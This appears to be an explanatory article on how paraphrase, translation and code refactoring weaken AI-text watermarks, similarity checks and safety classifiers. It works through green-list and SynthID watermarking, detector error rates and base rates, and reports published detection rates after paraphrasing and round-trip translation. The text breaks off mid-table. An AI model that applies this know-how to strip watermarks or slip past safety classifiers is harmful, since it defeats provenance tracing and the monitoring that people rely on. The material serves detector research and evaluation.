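# Meaning-preserving changes and the detection of AI output: paraphrase, translation and refactoring against watermarks, similarity tools and safety classifiers

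## Provenance, monitoring and how detectors are scored

A meaning-preserving transformation changes the wording of a text or the structure of a program without changing what the text says or what the program does. Paraphrase and translation do this for prose, and refactoring does it for code. People have always made such changes for ordinary reasons, and language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now make them in seconds. This matters for AI governance because many of the tools that trace AI output to its source, or monitor it for harm, rely on wording and structure, so a rewrite that preserves the content can change a tool's result.

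Two small examples will come back in later sections. Here is a sentence, followed by a paraphrase of it:

> The committee postponed the vote because two members were ill.
>
> With two members off sick, the committee put the vote back to a later date.

A reader learns the same thing from either, yet no run of three words from the first version appears in the second. The other example is a function in the programming language Python that adds up some prices and applies a tax:

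```python
def total_price(items, tax_rate):
    subtotal = sum(items)
    return subtotal * (1 + tax_rate)
```

After someone has renamed its variables, it looks like this:

```python
def total_price(prices, rate):
    base = sum(prices)
    return base * (1 + rate)
```

Both versions return the same number for the same prices and tax rate. Three names changed, in six places, but the operations run in the same order.

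### Two questions, and the signals that bear on them

Provenance is the question of where something came from. Teachers ask it about essays, and companies ask it about code they are about to ship. Monitoring is the question of whether something is harmful or forbidden, which chatbot operators must ask about very large numbers of requests and replies. Answering one question does not answer the other, because a person can write a fraudulent email without AI and a chatbot can write something harmless, such as a recipe.

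In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) separates three tasks related to provenance: judging whether a text resembles machine writing, tracing it to whatever produced it, and vouching that a given person wrote it in given circumstances, such as without help. An instructor who accuses a student is making a claim about a person, but a tool that reads only the finished essay can at best show that the wording resembles a machine's.

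A provenance signal is any evidence of where a text or program came from. Some signals are in the content itself. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the generating system puts into its output and that the holder of a secret key can test for. In text, it typically consists of subtle biases in word choice and style, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A similarity score measures how much two pieces of text or code share, so it requires a suspected original for comparison. A style detector is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into classes. It uses habits of writing or coding to assess whether AI produced something, and it needs neither a key nor an original. One such habit is unusually frequent use of the word "quietly", according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026).

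Other signals are attached to the content or kept by the provider. Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed note attached to a file that states where the file came from. Claude attaches one to supported image files in C2PA, an open format that camera makers also use. A log is a provider's record of what its model generated, which someone can search later for a match. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, points out in its account of the European Union's code of practice on marking AI content that logging needs a registry database. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes systems that search a database for passages close in meaning, so the wording need not be identical.

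The most important monitoring tool here is the safety classifier, a model trained to flag harmful requests or outputs. Some systems send flagged conversations to a human reviewer, while in others the software acts immediately. For example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when the biology classifier on its model Claude Fable 5 fires, the system passes the request to another model with less biological capability.

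### How a language model picks the next token

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. It then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. The software draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

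Anthropic illustrates this with the opening "The weather today was cold and". "Overcast" and "grey" are likely next words, and "sugary" is very unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "overcast" has a probability of 40%, "grey" has 35%, and all other tokens share the remaining 25%. The software generates a random number between 0 and 1. It writes "overcast" if the number is below 0.40, "grey" if it is between 0.40 and 0.75, and another token otherwise. For most purposes, a reader does not care which of the two likely words the software picks.

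A long passage contains many of these low-stakes choices, and a text watermark uses a secret key to influence them. Some steps offer no real choice. After "2 + 2 =" a single token holds nearly all the probability, and the same is true of much program code, where a different token would break the program. Entropy is the usual measure of this freedom. It is high where many tokens would do and close to zero where only one will. Paraphrase depends on the same freedom. Someone who rewrites the committee's sentence makes the open choices again ("put back" for "postponed"), and any pattern in the choices they replace is lost.

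### Error rates, thresholds and AUC

Most detectors give each item a score and flag it if the score reaches a threshold, which somebody has to choose. The true positive rate is the share of items the detector should flag that it does flag, and the false positive rate is the share of items it should not flag that it does. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, an audit of four AI-text detectors, Jabarian and Imas (2025) write the false positive rate as Pr[s ≥ τ | human-written], where s is the score and τ is the threshold. The true positive rate is the same expression for AI-written text. Raising the threshold can lower both rates but never raise them, so protecting more human writers from false accusations usually means missing more AI text.

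A detector might score three watermarked texts at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three unmarked texts at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.65 catches two of the three watermarked texts and flags none of the unmarked ones. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all three but produces one false positive.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarises a detector's scores without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen marked item scores above a randomly chosen unmarked one. The six texts above form nine such pairs, and the marked text scores higher in eight of them, so the AUC is 0.89. Perfect ordering gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, asked admissions staff at an American master's programme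 to judge which application essays came from AI, and the staff achieved an AUC of 0.70.

AUC can make a detector look more useful than it is, because it averages over all false positive rates and most users can tolerate only low ones. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text, Google's text watermark, on two language models. On prose, the AUC was 0.78 for one model and 0.82 for the other. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unwatermarked texts, the detector caught 39% of watermarked passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400 tokens. On code, the AUC was 0.55 and 0.57, close to guessing.

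Other summary figures have the same weakness. F1 combines the true positive rate with the share of flags that are right, at one threshold. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared their own safety classifier with a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on harmful requests. The two had almost the same F1, 88.8% and 88.5%. But when each could flag at most 5% of safe items, the classifier caught 78.6% of the harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. Their explanation is that scores derived from reasoning models cluster near 0 and 1, so a threshold high enough to stay within the 5% limit also misses many harmful requests.

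A detector can score messages well and still miss harmful ones if its cut-off is badly placed. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, audited a commercial text-safety service, Tuteliq Detect, on synthetic messages. For gambling harm in English, the service's risk score ranked every harmful message above every harmless one (an AUC of 1), but its recommended actions missed 14.4% of the harmful messages.

These figures depend on the test items as well as the detector. When the research group Epoch AI tested three style detectors on passages of about 500 words, the detectors missed at most 1% of the AI passages written from a plain prompt. At the same settings, they missed between 10% and 18% of those in which the models had imitated a particular author's style. False positive rates also vary with the material. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues, however, that a watermark detector can often come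 with a guaranteed limit on false positives, because it looks for a pattern that the generator planted on purpose, whereas the traits that a style detector relies on may turn up in human writing by coincidence.

### Base rates

How far a flag can be trusted also depends on the base rate, the share of checked items that the detector should flag. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them written by AI, with a detector that has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 900 of the AI-written essays and 90 of the 9,000 human ones. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is therefore 900 out of 990, or 91%.

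If the students who used AI paraphrase their essays and this lowers the true positive rate to 20%, the detector correctly flags only 200 essays. It still wrongly flags 90, because the human essays have not changed. Precision drops to 69%, and the share of flagged students who are innocent rises from one in eleven to almost one in three. The table also shows both cases for a pool in which AI wrote only 1% of the essays.

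| Essays by AI, out of 10,000 | True positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | AI essays missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 90 | 91% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 90 | 69% | 800 |
| 100 | 90% | 90 | 99 | 48% | 10 |
| 100 | 20% | 20 | 99 | 17% | 80 |

Schnell gives the example of a weaker detector, which flags 95% of AI essays and 5% of human ones. Only about 16% of its flags are correct when AI wrote 1% of the essays, compared with 95% when AI wrote half of them. AUC is the same in both cases because it does not depend on the base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, since the true rate is seldom known exactly.

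Real base rates differ widely. In the admissions study by Isley and colleagues, 56% of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one essay that a commercial detector judged to be mainly AI-written. The true figure is probably higher, because detector makers usually tune their products to avoid false accusations. The same detector flagged almost nobody in the three application rounds before ChatGPT, so a flag in a pool like the 2025 one is strong evidence. Monitors, by contrast, screen material that is nearly all harmless. The social-engineering detector in Tuzhykov's audit flagged 92.5% of harmful English messages and 4.3% of harmless ones. If one message in a hundred were harmful, its precision could be as low as 8.3%, based on the pessimistic end of both error estimates.

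### Why a missing signal proves little and a present one can mislead

The essay example also shows how much a teacher can learn from a clean result. Before anyone runs the detector, an essay from the pool with 1,000 AI-written essays has a 10% chance of being one of them. If the detector has a true positive rate of 90%, that chance falls to 1.1% for an unflagged essay (100 out of 9,010). With a true positive rate of 20%, it falls only to 8.2% (800 out of 9,710), so the teacher learns almost nothing from the clean result.

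A detector can fail to flag AI output for reasons other than a low true positive rate. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists several that apply to Claude's marks. The passage may be too short, or someone may have heavily edited, paraphrased or translated it. Saving a file in another format or taking a screenshot can remove the metadata. A test with Claude's key also cannot recognise text from another company's model, which would carry a different watermark or none.

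Even a correctly detected watermark doesn't establish who wrote a text. Claude's watermark indicates that Claude was probably involved at some point, but Anthropic concedes that it cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the watermark throughout, even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word of the translation. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) noted that press offices that use Claude only to tidy or translate a release drafted by a person may end up with an AI signature on it. Light proofreading is less of a concern, since a handful of corrections may be too few to register. Little is known about how often the cases between light proofreading and full translation set off a detector. Nemecek and colleagues note that the usual false positive rate assumes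 text with no watermark at all, and that few error rates have been published for mixed human and machine text.

Monitors face a similar difficulty, because harmful and harmless messages can share most of their words. Tuzhykov's test included harmless messages made by removing the demand for money or passwords from harmful ones and keeping most of the rest. The service flagged 10 of these 171 messages and none of the 99 everyday messages on unrelated subjects. It caught 95.1% of messages written by a perpetrator but only 63.6% of third-party reports of harm to someone else, though the test left out a setting the service offers for such reports.

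## What counts as preserving meaning, and why detectors are exposed

Whether a rewrite preserves meaning depends on how strict the standard is. A strict standard might require two programs to behave identically on every input, while a looser one requires only that they pass the same tests. Prose can express the same content in other words or in another language. Many disagreements about how well detectors withstand rewriting arise because studies use different standards and check them in different ways.

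### Grades of sameness

The strictest standard for preserving a program's meaning is identical behaviour on every input. In *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025) call two programs equivalent if, for every input, they either both stop with the same output or both run for ever. *EquiBench* (2025), a set of 2,400 pairs of programs for testing language models, uses much the same definition.

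Most software does more than return an output, so engineers also have to decide which effects count. *FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that refactor code, uses the term "observable contract" for everything a caller of the program can see. This includes return values, error conditions and printed output, while the algorithm and even the programming language can change. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), a case study of moving old software to a newer platform, counts a migrated feature as equivalent if it applies the same business rules and leaves the database in the same state.

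The contract matters even for the small function `total_price` from the previous section. Python lets a caller pass arguments by name, as in `total_price(items=[10, 20], tax_rate=0.2)`. That call works with the original and fails with the renamed version, whose parameters are `prices` and `rate`. The two versions are therefore equivalent only for callers who pass the arguments by position.

Passing the same tests is a weaker standard. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Two versions of `total_price` could both return 36 for the prices and tax rate above and still differ on an empty list.

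Prose has no outputs to compare, so a reader has to judge whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning. In the earlier example, replacing "ill" with "off sick" states that the two members were absent, which the original only implies. Few readers would object. Translation changes more of the wording. The German version "Der Ausschuss verschob die Abstimmung, weil zwei Mitglieder krank waren" shares no words with the English. Translators must also make choices that the original left open, such as whether an English "you" becomes the familiar "du" or the formal "Sie". Whether a mark on AI text has to survive translation is also a legal question in Europe, which a later section covers.

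### Why no algorithm can check equivalence in general

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem applies to whether two programs do the same thing, because that depends on their behaviour, but not to whether a program contains an `if` statement, which a simple search of its text can settle.

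The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result on the halting problem, which showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts, which is a contradiction.

Now suppose that someone had a perfect equivalence checker and wanted to know whether a program `a` stops on an input `i`. They could write these two functions:

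```python
def square(n):
    return n * n

def disguised(n):
    a(i)
    return n * n
```

The function `disguised` runs `a` on `i`, ignores the result and then returns the square of `n`. If `a` stops on `i`, the two functions give the same output for every `n`. If `a` runs for ever, `disguised` never returns. A perfect checker could therefore solve the halting problem for any `a` and `i` by comparing the two functions. Turing showed that this is impossible, so no perfect checker can exist. The general proof works the same way with other behaviours in place of squaring.

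The theorem rules out a procedure that correctly decides equivalence for every pair of programs, but particular pairs can still be proved equivalent. A compiler, for example, can safely rename a variable inside a function because the rules for doing so are simple. A single input on which two programs give different outputs proves that they are not equivalent, while no finite number of matching outputs proves that they are. Miceli Barone and colleagues built a training game on this asymmetry. One model writes a variant of a program that behaves differently, a second model looks for an input that exposes the difference, and running both programs on that input checks the answer.

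### What studies use instead

Researchers who test detectors may need thousands of rewritten samples, too many to prove each one equivalent to the original, so for code they usually rely on tests. In the benchmark SWE-bench, for example, AI systems try to fix reported faults in real software, and a fix counts as correct if a set of test files passes. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that those files may not cover everything the fix can affect.

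Refactored code can pass all its tests and still behave differently from the original. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six language models to simplify or speed up Python programs, and to return a program unchanged if they could not do so safely. They then ran each original and its refactoring on at least 1,000 automatically generated inputs. Depending on the model, between 19% and 35% of the refactorings gave a different output at least once. Of these 933 faulty refactorings, 202 (about 22%) passed every test that came with the dataset. The models, among them GPT-4o, are now well behind the best available, so the error rates are probably out of date. The weakness of the tests is a separate problem, and having more tests did not help. The dataset with the most tests per program missed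 a slightly larger share of the faults than the others. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly advises reviewers to treat a pass as evidence about the tested behaviour only.

A language model can also judge whether a change preserves meaning. In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026) collected 226 faults introduced by the automatic refactoring features of three popular Java programming tools. In one, the original program read the first element of a list only after checking that it should. The refactored program read it before the check and crashed because the list was empty. GPT-5.4 recognised 93.8% of the faults, but this figure does not measure how often the model would reject a sound refactoring. An ordinary compiler would also catch 185 of the 226 faults, because those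 programs no longer compiled.

For prose, the usual automatic test of whether a change preserves meaning is embedding similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and the cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. Many systems treat a high cosine similarity as a sign that two texts mean the same thing. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a deployed tool that was supposed to raise an alarm when a rewrite changed an instruction. The tool missed all 56 changes of meaning, including one that turned "Withhold the study drug" into "Administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness. That pair had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and the tool raised an alarm only below 0.60.

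Frias traces the failure to the way people write. Reversing an instruction often means changing one word, while restating it faithfully replaces most of its words. In the test material, reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, and full restatements about 6%. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two strongest of nine embedding set-ups distinguished them fairly well, with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.90. There were only ten pairs for each condition, but the results are a reason for caution about any study that uses embedding similarity as its only evidence that a paraphrase kept the meaning.

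Human readers are the remaining option. They can understand aspects of a text that a similarity score does not capture, but they do not always agree, and they can disagree widely about legal language.

### Four hard cases

Replacing "must" with "may" in a legal clause turns a duty into a choice. In *LexFlip*, Baral (2026) made 373 such edits to the French text of two Quebec statutes and scored them with several automatic measures. For each measure, Baral calculated how far the edit moved the score, as a percentage of the distance between the scores for an identical pair and an unrelated pair. Scores from seven measures based on embeddings moved by only 2% to 4%. The score from a model that checked whether each sentence logically follows from the other moved by 67%, though Baral cautions that the edits resemble the examples on which developers train such models.

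Baral also reanalysed ratings from five law students, who had scored 297 simplified insurance clauses from 1 to 10 for how well they kept the legal meaning. On 63% of the clauses, the highest and lowest scores were at least six points apart. Three of the students gave an average score of 7.6, and the other two gave an average of 4.3. The difference in length between the clause and its simplification predicted the average rating better than any of the embedding measures, probably because the students deducted points for omissions. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025), which introduced these clauses, found that scores from BERTScore, a common embedding measure, were higher than the human judges' ratings 82% of the time. Much of that excess came from a difference in scale. After Baral converted the scores to the students' scale, BERTScore was too high only about half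 the time.

Poetry raises a deeper doubt about whether a paraphrase can keep the meaning at all. In *The Heresy of Paraphrase*, Cleanth Brooks (1947) argued that a true poem is an experience, and that a statement about the experience cannot replace it. In *Poetry and the Possibility of Paraphrase*, Currie and Frascaroli (2021) accept that no single paraphrase can express everything a poem means, but they doubt that a poem has some meaning that no paraphrase could ever express. Their example is T. S. Eliot's line about three white leopards under a juniper tree. A full paraphrase would have to specify that there were exactly three leopards and that they were not underground. Each addition is accurate but suggests possibilities that the poem never raised. A prose summary is useless to someone who wants a poem, though it may be enough for a student who wants to know what happens in one.

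Running time is a similar problem for code. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, AI agents made 1,080 attempts to speed up existing software. Of the 774 results that passed every check of behaviour, 208 were slower than the original, and one image-processing program took about thirty times as long. That program is still equivalent to the original under the definition given above, but it would be unusable in a service that has to answer within a second.

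Computers ignore comments, the notes programmers leave in code for one another, so deleting them usually doesn't change what a program does. But deleting them can remove a warning that the next programmer needed. It can also remove the author's name or the licence, which may be the clearest evidence in the file of where the code came from.

### Published transformations that changed the code

Robustness studies often use a fixed list of transformations that their authors describe as semantics-preserving, such as turning one kind of loop into another. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, checked how far that description holds. They found 28 publications that used 94 different transformations. Nineteen of the publications shared their code, and four of those were suitable for transforming C and C++ functions. These four supplied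 39 transformations.

The team applied each of the 39 transformations to functions from real open-source projects and inspected up to 20 results by hand. They rejected a transformation as soon as they found a result that behaved differently from the original, and 23 failed. One moved the declaration of a counter inside a loop, which left a later loop referring to a variable that no longer existed. Another renamed variables but did not handle functions with embedded assembly code, a lower-level language.

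A single error was enough to reject a transformation, so rejecting 23 of the 39 transformations does not mean that the same share of rewritten programs was wrong. Some of the rejected transformations probably worked on the simpler code they were written for. The other 16 may also have faults that 20 examples did not reveal. Even so, the result weakens any claim that a detector failed on "equivalent" code when nobody checked the equivalence. If a rewrite breaks the program, a detector that misses it has only missed code that the user could not have used.

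### The argument in three premises

The general argument against detectors that examine finished content has three premises, each of which could be false for a given detector.

1. The detector reads form, so its result depends on wording or structure.
2. Many forms carry the same meaning, and most of them lack the signal.
3. Tools can reach those forms cheaply and keep the quality of the content.

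If all three hold, someone can remove the signal while keeping the content. But many people never rewrite what a model gives them, and a light rewrite may leave enough of the original wording for a detector to use.

The claim that detectors respond to form rather than meaning is easiest to support for watermarks. Many watermarks use the last few tokens to decide which next tokens to favour, and the detector needs those short runs to be intact. *Disappearing Ink* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such schemes as built around local token patterns rather than what a program does. For other detectors, the claim needs testing case by case. A detector whose scores hardly changed after heavy rewriting that preserved meaning would be a counterexample.

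A passage with 20 places where either of two wordings would do has 2²⁰ versions with the same meaning, a little over a million. A program has an unlimited number, because a programmer can always add another comment or a line that has no effect. Making these choices again without the watermark's key removes its pattern, as in the committee example. There are fewer versions where entropy is low, as in a quotation or a clause with fixed legal terms, but such text also leaves little room for a watermark.

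The evidence on cost and quality is more mixed. In half of the tasks set by Wang and colleagues, AI agents had to rewrite software in another programming language, which leaves no shared syntax with the original. These rewrites passed every check of behaviour for 65% of modules (median length 186 lines) but only 33% of packages (median 1,420 lines). When the agents kept the original language, 87% of their edits preserved behaviour. An attempt cost between $0.50 and $18.57 on average, depending on the system. The tasks also demanded faster code, which someone who only wants different code does not need. The checks were strict, and one revised package for handling network addresses failed although it satisfied 1,564 of 1,567 conditions. Rewriting at this level is already cheap, but rewriting a large program without breaking anything is much less reliable than changing a few names.

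For watermarks, researchers have turned a version of this argument into a formal proof. A later section covers the proof and the objections to it.

### The converse problem and the ways out

A detector that looks only at the finished text and is immune to faithful rewriting must treat an independent author who arrives at the same meaning exactly as it treats a copyist. Such a detector would have to base its result on meaning, which a faithful rewrite preserves. If D(x) is its result on a text x, then D(x) = D(y) whenever x and y have the same meaning, regardless of who wrote y.

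Independent authors often produce work with the same meaning. Two journalists at the committee's meeting would both report that illness delayed the vote. Any competent programmer who had to add tax to a list of prices would write code that behaves like `total_price`. SWE-bench relies on this too, since it accepts a fix from any system if the software then passes the tests. A provenance tool that treats such coincidences as evidence of a shared source will produce false positives.

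The more arbitrary the content two works share, the less likely it is that they share it by coincidence. Publishers of maps and dictionaries have sometimes inserted an invented street or word because a rival who includes it has almost certainly copied. A translator would carry the invented entry into the new language. In software, an odd bug that survives refactoring can also be evidence of copying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two programs share five peculiar details and that an independent author would have a one in 20 chance of producing each. If the details are unrelated, the chance of producing all five is one in 3.2 million. The calculation fails if both authors drew on the same earlier program, or if two language models learned the same mistake from the same data. A rewriter who notices a bug can also remove the evidence by fixing it.

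The other option is to keep the evidence outside the content. Paraphrasing cannot alter a provider's log or a signed statement about how a piece of software was built. The difficulty is then linking the record to the copy being examined. A signature on the original file does not cover a rewritten one, and searching a log for a paraphrased passage again requires comparing wording or meaning.

### Why harm is different from authorship

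Authorship depends on a text's history, which can differ between two texts with the same meaning. Harm usually depends on the meaning itself. Instructions for making a poison are dangerous in any wording, tone or language, and a rewrite that made them harmless would have changed what they tell the reader.

The converse problem therefore matters much less for a monitor. If two people independently write the same dangerous instructions, the monitor should flag both. Exceptions include copyrighted song lyrics, where the exact words matter, and requests whose danger depends on who is asking. But for most harmful content, a detector immune to rewording is at least a coherent goal. Rice's theorem still rules out a perfect detector for programs, because whether a program ever does something harmful is a non-trivial property of its behaviour.

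Even when there is something stable to detect, a classifier may not have learned to detect it. Whether a function contains a security flaw depends on what the function does. Hort and colleagues applied the 16 transformations that had passed their inspection to functions from a standard test set, then gave the results to two language models trained to find such flaws. The verdict changed in 49% of cases. Both models were already weak, with accuracies of about 65% and 62% on the original functions, but their task was to judge behaviour, and even changes to comments and spacing could reverse their answers.

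## Watermarks carried by word choice

A token-level watermark biases a language model's choice of individual tokens, and a detector looks for that bias in the finished text. The watermark's designer decides exactly what the detector counts, so simple arithmetic can show roughly how much of the bias remains after a rewrite. The standard example is the green list, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*.

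### The green list

The watermark changes how the software picks each token:

1. The language model computes its raw score for every token in the vocabulary, as usual.
2. A hash function turns a secret key and the preceding token, or the last few tokens, into a number that looks random. The same inputs always give the same number.
3. That number determines a random split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green share, written γ, is often a half or a quarter.
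4. The software adds a constant, δ, to the raw score of every green token.
5. It converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token.

Because the probabilities come from the exponentials of the scores, adding δ multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. In the earlier weather example, "overcast" had a probability of 40% and "grey" had 35%. Suppose "overcast" is green, "grey" is red and the remaining probability is split evenly between the lists. With δ at 2, "overcast" rises to about 68% and "grey" falls to 8%. A different preceding word would produce different lists, and the bias might then favour "grey".

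The bias has little effect when one token is far more likely than the others. If "4" has a probability of 99% after "2 + 2 =" and is red, the bias lowers that probability only to about 96%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that bans red tokens. It is easier to analyse, but it would sometimes prevent a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

### Counting green tokens

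The detector needs the key but not the language model. It recomputes the lists at each position and counts how many tokens are green. A person writing without the key should pick green tokens at about the rate γ, so the detector measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens and T is the total number of tokens. The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green count in unwatermarked text. A threshold of z = 4 should wrongly flag about three unwatermarked texts in 100,000.

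That rate holds only if the colours of different tokens are independent, and they aren't when a phrase repeats, because it gets the same colours every time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated phrase only once. The false positive rate also depends on the details of the scheme. In *VOW*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran detectors on a million unwatermarked texts at a nominal rate of one false positive in 100,000. A scheme that hashes one preceding token to choose its green list produced the expected 10 false positives, while a more complicated variant with a four-token context produced 136.

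Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each step, and the detector counts 130 green tokens. Chance would give 100, so z = 30/√50 = 4.24 and the detector flags the text. If a rewrite of the same length preserves half the 30 extra green tokens, the count drops to 115 and z to 2.12, well below the threshold. The table compares this with a text five times as long.

| Tokens | Green tokens | z | Green tokens after the rewrite | z after the rewrite |
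|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 130 | 4.24 | 115 | 2.12 |
| 1,000 | 650 | 9.49 | 575 | 4.74 |

The longer text stays above the threshold because the excess grows in proportion to T, while the chance variation grows only with the square root of T. Halving the excess therefore quadruples the length a detector needs. The z-score reaches 4 after about 178 tokens at the original 65% green, and after about 711 at 57.5%.

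With a stronger bias, a text can also lose more green tokens before detection fails. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated 200-token texts with a small model, OPT-1.3B, the average text had 159.5 green tokens, a z of 8.4. Losing half of the excess over chance would reduce z to 4.2, just above the threshold.

In a follow-up, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) asked volunteers to try to remove the watermark from answers by rewriting them. The detector could still usually find it after about 800 tokens, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. That is encouraging for a long essay but not for an email. When the team asked GPT-3.5 to paraphrase long passages, it often summarised them instead, sometimes cutting more than half the length and so leaving less text to test. If none of the excess of favoured words survives,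 a longer text doesn't help.

### Why a longer context breaks sooner

A rewritten text provides evidence of a green-list watermark only where a token and all the preceding tokens in its hash are still together. If each token survives a rewrite with probability 0.8, independently of the others, a pair survives with probability 0.8² = 0.64 and a run of five with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. In the 200-token example, z would fall from 4.24 to about 2.7 if the hash uses one preceding token, and to about 1.4 if it uses four.

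Real rewrites keep some phrases whole and replace others, so long runs survive more often than this calculation implies, but they can still disappear quickly. In the paraphrase of the committee's sentence, six of the ten original words reappear (treating each word as a token and ignoring capitals). Three of the nine original pairs of adjacent words survive ("the committee", "the vote" and "two members"), but no run of three does.

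Designers accept this weakness because a longer context protects the key. If the hash uses only one preceding token, an outsider who collects enough output could work out which words the watermark favours after each word. Each additional token makes this much harder. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend a context of two or three tokens for the basic scheme.

Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) removed the context altogether in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*. Their scheme, Unigram, uses a single green list for every position, so a word keeps its colour wherever a rewriter moves it. All six surviving words in the committee's sentence would still count. In the team's own tests with three paraphrasing models, including ChatGPT, Unigram consistently outperformed the original green list. However, a single list is easier for an outsider to learn. Repetition is also a bigger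 problem, because a human article about committees will use "committee" many times, and if that word is green, every use looks like evidence of a watermark.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google uses SynthID-Text on its Gemini models, and Anthropic uses it for Claude. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) described it in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. It has no green list. Instead, candidate tokens compete in a knockout tournament, which *MirrorMark* (2026) sets out step by step:

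1. The software computes a seed from the key and the preceding tokens, usually four of them.
2. It draws 2^m candidates from the model's ordinary next-token distribution, where m is the number of rounds. A likely token can appear several times.
3. It pairs the candidates at random. A function that depends on the seed gives each token a score between 0 and 1, and the higher-scoring candidate in each pair goes through.
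4. Each later round uses a new scoring function, and the last remaining candidate becomes the next token.

A two-round tournament needs four candidates. Suppose the software draws "overcast", "grey", "overcast" and "windy", and the first-round scores are 0.6 for "overcast", 0.9 for "grey" and 0.1 for "windy". "Grey" beats the first "overcast", and the second "overcast" beats "windy". In the final, "overcast" gets a new score of 0.7 and "grey" gets 0.2, so the software writes "overcast". A detector with the key can later recompute the winner's two scores, which average 0.65. Over a long unwatermarked text, such scores should average about 0.5.

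Researchers have tested versions with up to 30 rounds. Running every match in a 30-round version would take more than a billion candidates per token, but the software can instead adjust the model's probabilities round by round, as *TextSeal* (2026) explains. With two candidates per match, the scores favour no token on average, so across many seeds each token appears as often as it would without the watermark. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) notes that using more than two candidates per match strengthens the watermark but loses this property.

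Later rounds provide weaker evidence because fewer distinct candidates remain. One version of the detector therefore gives those rounds less weight, according to *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025). Another version uses a classifier trained on sample texts. *TextSeal* prefers the same form of z-test as the green list uses, because the false positive rate must be known if a detection might be used to accuse someone.

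*Watermarking* (2026) reports that Google's evaluation of about 20 million live Gemini responses found no statistically significant drop in user feedback. The evaluation also found that editing and paraphrasing weaken detection. This happens because a token's scores depend on that token and the four before it, so the scores stay the same only if all five stay together.

### What happened when researchers rewrote the text

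*Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents the broadest comparison, a test platform called WaterPark that includes ten leading watermarks. The team set each detector to flag 1% of unwatermarked texts. They paraphrased the watermarked texts at moderate strength with the paraphrasing model Dipper, and separately translated them into French and back. The table shows the share of these altered texts that each detector still caught. The first two models in the table continued web text, and Qwen summarised research papers.

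| Model that wrote the text | Watermark | Unmodified | Paraphrased | To French and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Green list | 99.2% | 85.8% | 65.2% |
| OPT-1.3B | Unigram | 96.4% | 91.6% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 | Green list | 89.6% | 33.4% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3 | Unigram | 81.4% | 63.3% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Green list | 99.3% | 48.5% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Unigram | 99.3% | 87.7% | 92.1% |
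| Qwen2.5-14B | SynthID-Text | 99.8% | 49.8% | 23.2% |

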